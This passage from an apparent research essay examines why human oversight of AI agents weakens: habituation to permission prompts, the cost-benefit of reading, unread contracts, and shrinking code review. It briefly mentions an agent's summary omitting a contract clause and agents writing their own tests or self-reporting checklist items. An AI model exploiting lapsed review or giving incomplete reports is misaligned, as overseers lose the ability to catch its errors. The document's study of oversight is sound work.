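Other researchers put less weight on the evidence people want and more on whether they are paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers' minds wander more often when targets are rare, and that they miss the targets that appear during these lapses. Motor habit may also contribute, since someone who has pressed "nothing there" two hundred times can press it again before taking in the image. Both mind wandering and habit can affect a developer clicking through permission prompts.

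Feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right, apparently because a long run of "correct, nothing there" taught them how rare the targets were. A developer who approves a command and sees nothing break gets a similar lesson, even if the command did damage that will surface next month. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes shift the other way and start counting milder cases as part of a category that has become rare. A reviewer who never hears how the approved contracts turned out could therefore become stricter rather than more lenient.

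The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments also set the target rate between 2% and 5%, which may be well above the rate of harmful commands in real coding work. The participants were searching images, and reading a contract or code involves different skills, so the numbers shouldn't carry over directly.

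### Prompts that people stop seeing

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal, and it doesn't require boredom or a decision to ignore anything. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings, and activity in the visual areas fell sharply the second time a warning appeared. When the team later showed people the same warnings on five consecutive days, the response recovered somewhat overnight, but not to the previous day's starting level. In the team's three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones became less likely over time to heed warnings about risky permissions.

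Permission prompts are likely to lead to automatic approval because they look the same each time, interrupt the reviewer, and nearly always precede something harmless.

Organisations can go through a similar process. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to explain NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, but the shuttles returned safely each time, and the damage came to seem acceptable.

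In 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, compared approving agents' actions to responding to hospital alarms. Brandwine said a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day in an emergency room but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually somebody misses a real emergency. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Brandwine expects reviewers to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. This is an experienced manager's judgement, and Brandwine gave no measurements. Amazon also sells tools for building agents, and agents are more attractive to customers if nobody has to approve each step.

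Habituation and normalisation of deviance predict different behaviour from a new reviewer. Someone who has never seen the prompt isn't habituated to it, so they should read it carefully for a while. But if everyone else on the team approves without reading, the newcomer may start doing the same in the first week.

The nurse's delay may also be reasonable. If nearly all the alarms are false, a nurse with six patients has good reason to finish dressing a wound before responding to the next alarm.

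### When reading doesn't pay

Suppose an agent makes small purchases for a firm, and a manager can read each proposal carefully before approving it. As before, p is the share that are bad and d is the catch rate. If L is the average loss from a bad purchase that goes through and c is the cost of reading one proposal, reading pays only if

p × d × L > c

Suppose careful reading catches half of the bad purchases, each bad purchase costs the firm $400, and reading a proposal takes $3 worth of the manager's time. If one purchase in 20 is bad, reading a proposal saves $10 on average, so it is worth doing. If the agent improves until only one in 200 is bad, reading saves $1 on average and still costs $3. Reading breaks even when 1.5% of purchases are bad.

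A better agent is also likely to get more work. The table is based on the assumptions that the firm makes ten times as many purchases once the agent has improved, and that the manager reads only when doing so is worthwhile.

| | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that are bad | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Average saving from reading one proposal | $10 | $1 |
| Does the manager read? | Yes | No |
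| Purchases per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bad purchases that go through | 2.5 | 5 |
| Yearly loss from them | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The yearly loss doubles even though each purchase is safer and the manager has made no mistake. Reading all 1,000 proposals would cost $3,000 and prevent only $1,000 of losses.

The psychological effects further reduce the savings from reading proposals. In Wolfe's experiment, the catch rate fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%, when targets were rare. With a similar drop here, reading one of the better agent's proposals would save 75 cents instead of $1.

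Even when the average loss is $400, a few purchases could lose $50,000 each. With the same fault rate and catch rate, reading one of those saves an average of $125 and costs $3. A manager who stops reading everything because the average purchase is small is using the right formula, but needs to apply it to the large purchases separately.

The manager who spends time on the review may also not be the one who bears the loss, which can fall on the firm or its customer. If a bad purchase leads only to an uncomfortable conversation for the manager, the manager's own L is far below $400, and skipping the review can be sensible for the manager but bad for the firm. Anthropic's testers were in this position because the code belonged to someone else.

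Finally, p, the share of bad deals, may change. A supplier who realises that nobody reads the terms has a reason to slip in worse ones. p then rises until reading is worthwhile again, which in this example happens at 1.5%. An agent that makes honest mistakes has no such motive, so its p needn't rise when the manager stops reading.

Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about the operators of industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including watching for the machine's failures. But the machine is there because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator is poorly placed to judge its work. Bainbridge also cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch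 a screen for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Because skill fades without practice, and operators get little practice when failures are rare, the systems that rarely fail may need the most spending on operator training.

The inequality adds a reason to those in Bainbridge's argument. Even an operator with perfect attention and undiminished skill would gain less and less from checking as the machine improved. Both arguments lead to a situation where an agent is good enough that nobody checks it but still makes enough mistakes, across enough deals, to do serious harm.

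### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes reject automated advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

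Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong and people could have checked it against a guide, about 18% of the public and 8% of the cadets switched to the wrong answer.

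Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' greater training in AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft. In practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

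Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably includes some trials in which people had answered correctly, heard the AI agree and left their answer alone, because the study counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. Kahn and colleagues say they included only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their 1,592 trials for the public are about as many as all the easier trials in which an AI gave any advice. The experiment shows that people seldom change an answer they have committed to, but it is weaker evidence that they distrust machines.

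False alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated system, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Permission prompts are automated warnings too, and a developer who clicks through them trusts them too little. The usual description of this behavior covers only the developer's apparent overtrust in the agent.

### Is the reviewer biased or saving effort?

Several findings are consistent with the idea that reviewers check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* cites related work that found explanations reduce overreliance on AI when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

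People also seem more prone to automation bias when they have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Experts also know more, so this comparison can't separate motivation from skill. It is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion if experts show the bias, but to a lesser degree.

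Other findings are harder to explain as a saving of effort. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they could have checked them by glancing at another part of the same screen. Even a glance may have seemed like too much effort, since they had a joystick task to attend to and little to lose. But saving effort doesn't explain why some pilots remembered cues that weren't there, because someone who has decided not to check should know that they didn't.

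Many results fit both accounts. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Either complacency or reasonable trust in the aid could explain this. The decline in Anthropic's coding sessions is equally ambiguous. Testers would catch less if they were tired, but also if they were alert and had lowered their estimate of the danger after seeing fifty harmless prompts. A break would help only if they were tired.

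New wording or a different layout may help a reviewer who has stopped noticing the prompt. If a reviewer has decided that reading it isn't worth the effort, checking has to become easier or mistakes have to have worse consequences for the reviewer. One way to find out which kind of reviewer Anthropic's testers were would be to pay them a large bonus for each dangerous command they refused, without changing the prompts.

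A sensible decision to stop reading can also become a mistake without the reviewer noticing. The decision depends on p, and reading is one of the main ways to learn p. Suppose the manager stops when one purchase in 200 is bad, and a software update then makes bad purchases ten times as common. A manager who reads nothing won't find out until the losses arrive. Had the manager kept reading a random 100 proposals, they would most likely have caught no bad ones before the update and probably two or three after it.

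## Do people read the contracts they accept?

Most people had spent years approving text they hadn't read before an AI agent first asked for their approval. Almost every app, shop and website has a contract that people can accept by clicking "I agree". Researchers have studied these clicks for much longer than they have studied agents, and with far larger samples.

The best-known figures come from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), which tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. The visitors didn't know their reading was being studied. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A 2009 working paper by Bakos and colleagues, with a smaller sample (45,091 households and 66 companies), counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for even one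 second. It also found that shoppers opened licences more often when they had more reason to worry, because the company was small or the product was free, but even then very few did.

The licences may have been hard to find. In 2009 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that drafts model rules, recommended that software sellers use clickwraps, contracts that a buyer accepts by clicking a button such as "I agree". It hoped that more people would read the terms. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), tested whether they did by using browsing records from 81 software retailers to compare clickwraps with browsewraps, which sit behind a link that the buyer can ignore.

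| Visits in which the shopper opened the licence | Clickwrap | Browsewrap |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least 2 pages of the site | 8 of 11,184 (0.07%) | 40 of 120,545 (0.03%) |
| Viewed at least 5 pages | 7 of 4,513 (0.16%) | 37 of 67,769 (0.05%) |
| Started to check out | 2 of 381 (0.52%) | 4 of 4,485 (0.09%) |

At the checkout, clickwrap shoppers had to state that they agreed to a licence they could open with one click, and 379 of 381 didn't open it. Averaged over six ways of counting visits, clickwraps raised readership by 0.36 percentage points, and most of that gain comes from a single count in which 3 of 205 buyers opened the licence. Those who did open one rarely stayed long enough to read it. The average licence was about 2,300 words long and would take roughly nine minutes to read, but among visitors who viewed at least two pages, half of the clickwrap readers left within about a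 minute.

### Agreeing to give up a kidney

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested whether people accept terms they would likely object to if they read them, which browsing records can't show. They invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a new social network that they had made up. Its terms of service required members to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed NameDrop to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. The terms should have taken at least fifteen minutes to read, but students spent 51 seconds on them on average. 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

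In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, this time with terms that required users to give up a kidney within six months of signing up, and 83.4% accepted. Four people mentioned the kidney when asked afterwards what concerned them about NameDrop's policies.

The 83 people (16.6%) who refused the terms didn't necessarily catch the clause. Only four participants mentioned the kidney, and on average those who refused hadn't spent significantly longer on the text than those who agreed. Many of them may have been wary of a new social network. The experiment had no comparison group that saw ordinary terms, so it couldn't show how many people would have refused anyway. Spending longer on the page wasn't much of a safeguard. Thirty-seven people kept the terms open for five minutes or more, and at least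 33 of them, about nine in ten, didn't mention the kidney.

The participants knew that they were evaluating a website for a survey, and those in the second experiment were told that they could delete their accounts afterwards. Some may have noticed the clause and thought it too silly to mention. This makes the 98% figure somewhat less reliable, but 51 seconds is still too short to read the terms.

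### Consent boxes and habit

The look of a request can matter as much as its content. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed twelve versions of a consent box to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a box resembled a software licence, the more often people accepted it. They accepted less often when the request was polite or the wording of the buttons suggested that the choice was voluntary.

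Böhme and Köpsell think that people had learned from years of licence agreements to treat such boxes as obstacles. This is habituation, but the users had carried the habit from one kind of message to another that only looked similar. They had also gone out of their way to get a privacy tool. If an agent's approval screen looks like a licence agreement, its users may bring the same habit to the first contract they approve.

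Cookie banners, the boxes that ask website visitors to accept tracking, have produced similar results. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), which reports experiments on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, found that fewer than 0.1% allowed every use of their data when they had to opt in. But in *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner wasn't designed to push them. Hiding some options behind extra clicks made people more likely to choose the ones that were easier to reach. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, which includes an experiment with only 40 participants, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

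These experiments are about consent more than error detection, since a person who accepts cookies hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But if moving one button changes the answer of roughly one person in five, the click doesn't reliably show what people wanted.

### Why people skip the text

In *Blind Consent?* (Plaut and Bartlett, 2011), 182 students described what they do with online agreements. More than 80% said they read nothing or almost nothing. Of these non-readers, about a third said the agreements were too long, and some 30% said they were all the same. Around a fifth said they had no choice but to accept, and similar shares said the terms were irrelevant to them or that they didn't care. Students who enjoyed hard thinking were no more likely to read the agreements than the others, which counts against the idea that people skip contracts because they dislike mental effort in general.

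Most of these reasons are beliefs about whether reading is worthwhile, so Plaut and Bartlett tried to change them. They built a fake music website with terms adapted from those of iTunes, and analysed how 240 other students dealt with them. Students saw a note about the terms, then the terms themselves, either in full or as a short list of the main points. Telling students that these terms differed from those of other sites added about 62 seconds of reading time to the full version. Telling them that they could change the terms added 24 seconds, and telling them that the terms were relevant to them added 14. Notes that most users read the terms, or that a reputable company backed them, had no reliable effect.

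Reading for longer didn't help students understand the full version much. The short list raised the average score on a quiz about the terms from 57% to 69%, compared with about 43% for guessing. Only 13 students refused the terms, and ten of them had seen the short list. When students could change the terms, nobody refused them and nine made changes, five of them to stop the site from sharing their personal information. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some people will act on a term they dislike if they can find it and do something about it.

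### Can a few readers protect everyone?

Many economists and lawyers were not worried about unread contracts because of the informed-minority argument. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made the classic version of it in 1979. A seller who can't tell which customers read the terms has to offer everyone the same ones. If enough customers read the terms and go elsewhere when the terms are bad, the seller does better to offer good ones, which also benefits customers who don't read them.

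How many readers is enough? Suppose a seller earns m on each sale, a fairer term would cost the seller c per customer, and a share r of customers will read the contract and leave if the term is missing. Leaving the term out saves c per customer but loses the profit on the readers, so the fairer term pays only if

r × m > c

If the seller makes a profit of $50 per sale and one in three customers reads the contract (the share in a numerical example by Schwartz and Wilde), the seller would pay up to about $16.67 per customer for fairer terms. If only 0.2% of customers read it, the seller would pay no more than ten cents per customer.

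In the 2009 working paper, Bakos and colleagues made a similar calculation for a real contract term, a promise of maintenance and support. They estimated that software sellers would find it cheaper to lose every customer who reads the contract than to offer that promise, and that this would probably still be true if ten or even a hundred times as many customers read it.

The argument also depends on readers leaving when they find bad terms. Marotta-Wurgler's later study, *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), found that people who read a software licence were equally likely to buy however one-sided it was. So this market had too few readers, and bad terms didn't deter them. The argument could still hold in other markets. Software licences are long, and most of the products were cheap. People might read more before they take out a mortgage, but that needs its own evidence.

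A single reader can still make a difference by publicising an objectionable term. Plaut and Bartlett recall that Facebook once changed its terms to keep a licence over material its users had deleted. Users seemed not to notice until a consumer blog publicised the change, and more than 38,000 of them then joined a protest group. One reader with an audience could alert the others because the same terms applied to every user.

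### The case for not reading

In *The Myth of the "Opportunity to Read" in Contract Law* (2008), Ben-Shahar says he thinks consumers are sensible to skip the small print, because reading it is "boring, incomprehensible, alienating, time consuming, but most of all pointless." The terms mostly deal with events that will never happen. Even a buyer who understands a limit on the seller's liability can't tell whether it is a bad deal, because the limit also helps keep the price down. A more generous clause might raise the price for everyone and mainly benefit the few customers willing to sue.

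On this view, other things protect the buyer. Sellers have reputations to lose, which Bakos and colleagues considered the most notable remaining check on them. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that are exploitative or that no reasonable customer would expect, and some rules apply whatever the contract says. Legal scholars drafting a restatement of American consumer contract law likewise described the buyer who clicks to accept a contract as trusting that "the law will protect me from its bite", as quoted in Public Citizen's *ALI's Proposed Restatement of Consumer Contracts*. Ben-Shahar would add ratings and labels for contracts, like those for restaurants and food, so that buyers could learn something useful without reading the text.

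Some evidence suggests that sellers don't take full advantage of unread terms. Marotta-Wurgler cites an earlier comparison of 515 software sellers, in which contracts that buyers could see only after paying were no more one-sided than contracts available beforehand. Sellers' concern for their reputations could explain this. But if almost nobody reads either kind of contract, sellers gain nothing by hiding the terms until after payment, and the two kinds would look alike even if both were bad for buyers.

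Ben-Shahar accepts that legal doctrines protect people who don't read contracts only in a small set of circumstances. No court would enforce a clause that took a customer's kidney, but a court is much more likely to enforce an ordinary clause that costs the customer a few hundred dollars.

People who accept a contract without reading it may still be blamed for its terms. In *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014), participants judged short stories about customers and their contracts. When they thought about how the contract was made, they doubted that agreeing to small print was meaningful consent. But once an unfavourable term had caused harm, they blamed the customer for agreeing to it, even if reading it would have been a great burden. A click can therefore shift responsibility to someone who caught no errors and whose consent was doubtful.

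### When an agent has negotiated the terms

The defence of not reading depends heavily on thousands of people getting the same contract, which may not be true of a contract that an agent has negotiated. For example, if the accounting firm's IT support supplier puts the three-year renewal clause in every contract, another customer may already have complained about it. But if the supplier added the clause during this negotiation, no other customer will see it and no blog will expose it. The manager can't tell from the approval screen which happened.

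The informed-minority argument also depends on suppliers offering everyone the same terms, which they don't have to do when they negotiate contracts individually. A supplier who has seen a firm approve three contracts within seconds can give that firm a worse fourth one while treating careful customers well, so the careful customers no longer protect the careless one. Reputation becomes a weaker check on suppliers too, since customers with different contracts can't easily compare them. The company that provides the agent has a reputation to protect, but a bad clause will damage it only if someone notices the clause and traces it to the agent.

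In other respects, the manager has better reasons to read than a software shopper does. The typical product in Marotta-Wurgler's sample cost about $49, while three more years at $1,850 a month come to $66,600. With that much money at stake, fourteen pages are worth reading even if the chance of finding something bad is small. The manager can also send the agent back to get the clause removed. The students' reading time rose most with the notes saying that the terms were different and that they could change them, and both are true of a negotiated contract. People who approve such contracts may well read more than one in 500 of them.

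Wilkinson-Ryan describes one of the first studies of how businesses use contracts, in which Stewart Macaulay found that even business people didn't read the contracts they regularly signed. They relied on their general sense of the deal and of the other side. A manager whose AI agent did the bargaining may never have spoken to the supplier, and so has less to rely on if the contract goes unread than one who bargained with the supplier for a week.

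According to Wilkinson-Ryan, people regard consent to negotiated terms as more meaningful than consent to small print. That makes sense when the person who agrees also negotiated the terms. But when an AI agent negotiates and the person it represents only clicks to accept, others may treat that person's click as more meaningful consent than it is.

Agents could also make unread contracts less of a problem by reading them for customers. Bakos and colleagues concluded that shoppers stay uninformed because the terms, though easy to open, take time and effort to read and understand. An AI model can read a 2,300-word licence in seconds. If one customer in ten had an agent that read the licence and went elsewhere when it was bad, the seller in the $50 example would have reason to spend up to $5 per customer on fairer terms, instead of ten cents. The informed minority might then exist, made up largely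 of AI agents. But customers would have to let their agents turn down products they wanted, and the people who read licences in Marotta-Wurgler's data didn't turn down such products themselves.

When an agent negotiates a contract, the principal also depends on what the agent reports. The students who saw a short list of terms understood more because Plaut and Bartlett had made sure it covered the important provisions. The accounting firm's manager also had a short list, but it left out the renewal clause.

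## How much of a long transcript or document do reviewers check?

The accounting firm's manager had fourteen pages of contract to read. The transcript of the negotiation, which records the agent's messages, reasoning and actions, could be far longer. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading a 60,000-word transcript once takes a little over four hours, not counting time to open files the agent mentions or check prices it quotes. Even the 7,230 words that Magentic-One's agents exchanged about presidents' birthplaces would take about half an hour.

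In twenty minutes, the manager can read about 4,760 words, or 8% of the transcript. If there is one fault, equally likely to be anywhere, and the manager would recognise it on sight, they have an 8% chance of catching it. Some faults only show up when a reader compares two passages, such as a price the supplier offered early on and a higher one the agent accepted later. If the manager picks passages at random, the chance of reading both is about 0.6%.

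Reviewers choose deliberately which passages to read, and a good reviewer goes straight to the ones likely to contain problems. The share of problems they catch in a long transcript therefore depends a lot on how well they choose.

### Three ways to shorten an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work using the standard display, which lists the plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

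One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, and some didn't follow up on their doubts. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

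The second study tried three shorter displays. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written answer that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of assumptions the agent had made. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the flowchart itself may also have contributed. It mostly shows the agent's process, which can be sensible even when the agent copies down the wrong price, and participants who approved a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

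In the third study, the researchers attached the checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks each, four with the original display and four with the new one, and had about five minutes per task. Half of the tasks had wrong answers. The counts in the table were calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

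| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when approving a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but that is only two more correct judgements out of 48, and both came from participants rejecting fewer good answers. Participants still caught 54% of the errors. They worked slightly faster and caught errors about 40 seconds sooner, but their confidence rose most when they were wrong.

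With the original display, participants were noticeably less sure of their mistaken approvals than of their correct ones. A firm could therefore have asked reviewers how confident they were and rechecked the doubtful cases. With the new display, this difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick marks were the cause, because the checklist showed a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong.

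With 12 people, most of these differences could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence for missed errors is barely statistically significant. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have helped them equally with both displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### What developers look at and what they skip

Interviews give some idea of what people do when they aren't being timed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

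These developers put a lot of effort into writing instructions, agreeing on a plan with the agent and going over the result, but they rarely watched the agent work. When they looked at its reasoning, they usually skimmed it. This seems to conflict with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which more than half of developers said they watched the agent's output. But the interviewed developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there may have been little to watch.

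Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used when they reviewed finished work. Some judged the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the agent had sometimes written the tests too. Many skimmed file names, change summaries or the agent's stated reasons for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust the agent when the work involved an unfamiliar programming language or library, so they checked least when they were also least likely to notice a mistake by chance.

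Relying on tests is a better shortcut than relying on the agent's plan. A good test runs the code, so it gives evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's description, whereas a plan doesn't show whether the agent followed it.

How closely people checked also depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would need to know how the code worked to make decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Both policies seem reasonable. Corrections are a harder problem because an agent asked to fix one fault may also change other parts of the code, so a careful developer has to review everything again each time.

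Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They didn't measure how many faults reviewers missed with each shortcut, and people in interviews may describe their habits as more careful than they are.

### When the amount of code doubles

Code review offers better measurements because software companies record who approved each change. A developer submits a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague usually has to approve before it goes in. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

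Pull requests per active developer at the company doubled as intended, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

Human review didn't keep up. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. It would be surprising if reviewers had found time to read all the extra code and had nothing more to say about it, though some who approved without comment may have read the code and found nothing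 wrong.

But the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. If reviewers were missing more faults, that share would probably have risen.

As with refunds and cancellations, the count misses faults that nobody notices. It also misses faults that developers repair with a new change. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. But they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature.

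The reversion rate also fails to measure most of what code review is for. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a Microsoft finding that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. According to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most of the problems reviewers find concern how easy the code will be to understand and change later. Developers rarely undo a change because it is hard to read. The difficulty emerges a year later, when somebody has to modify the code. Human review at this company could therefore have become much worse at catching these problems without affecting the reversion rate.

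There are more favourable explanations too. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or the AI-written code may have had fewer faults. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but don't rule out a slower decline, which seems about right.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no detected AI use. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, the same share as before, so counting sign-offs alone would not have revealed the drop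 in comments on those changes.

The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, over far more code. The estimate is rough because the figures cover somewhat different groups of people, but it is consistent with the three commented reviews a month at He and colleagues' company. In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

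### Larger changes and later files

Even before agents wrote code, reviewers missed many faults in small changes. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They hid two common programming mistakes in the change, one in the first file and one in the last, and swapped those two files for about half the participants. Thirty participants found neither.

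One of the mistakes was a missing case in a rule about customer discounts. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other mistake showed a weaker difference in the same direction, which could be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for about eight and a half minutes on average and the last for about six. Around three quarters of them didn't think a file's position had affected their ability to find the mistakes.

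If reviewers' attention fades within five short files, they should do worse on a change of fifty. *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) describes an experiment in which 50 developers each did one small review and two large ones. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports that they performed significantly better on the small changes. An older industry rule of thumb, in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, is to review no more than 400 lines at a time, and no more than 500 lines an hour. The study behind it came from a company that sells review software, so the exact limits deserve some caution. If an agent writes 5,000 lines in an afternoon, reviewing them at 500 lines an hour takes ten hours.

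*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that any given file's odds of receiving a comment fall by about 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request. Ten additional files would lower those odds by about 60%.

The smallest changes aren't necessarily the safest. Rahman and colleagues also checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix, which would suggest that the earlier review had missed something. It was a bug fix for more than 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and 59% in those with more than twenty. The measure is crude, since it labels more than half of all files as faulty. But the researchers plausibly suggest that a reviewer who sees only a small piece may lack the context to judge it, as with the small concessions to the IT supplier.

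### When lawyers read every document

Document review in litigation is a fair test of whether reviewers would catch nearly everything if reading were their whole job. In American lawsuits and government investigations, a company may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, so it pays lawyers to go through its files and decide which ones qualify.

In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot published a study of a document review from the US government's investigation of Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. In the original review, 225 lawyers had spent about four months on some 1.6 million documents. The researchers gave a random sample of 5,000 to two new teams of professional reviewers. Each team selected only about half of the documents in the sample that the original lawyers had marked as relevant. Both teams selected only 28% of the documents that at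 least one of them had selected.

Reviewers can disagree about relevance without either being wrong. But when Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack re-examined disagreements from a similar exercise in 2012, they concluded that most were plain errors and few were borderline cases. If a hidden renewal clause is easier to recognise than a relevant email, a contract reviewer should do better than these lawyers. Still, the study is a reason not to use one person's complete reading as the standard for everything else.

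Lawyers, like Grunde-McLaughlin's participants, have misjudged how much they missed. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers use a computer to search about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found only about 20%.

### Checking the summary instead of the work

The obvious answer to a 60,000-word transcript is a one-page summary. But a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is checking the summary. Suppose that a share s of all faults is visible in it, and that the reader spots a share r of those. The catch rate is then

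d = s × r

If the summary reveals one fault in five, even a perfect reader catches only 20%.

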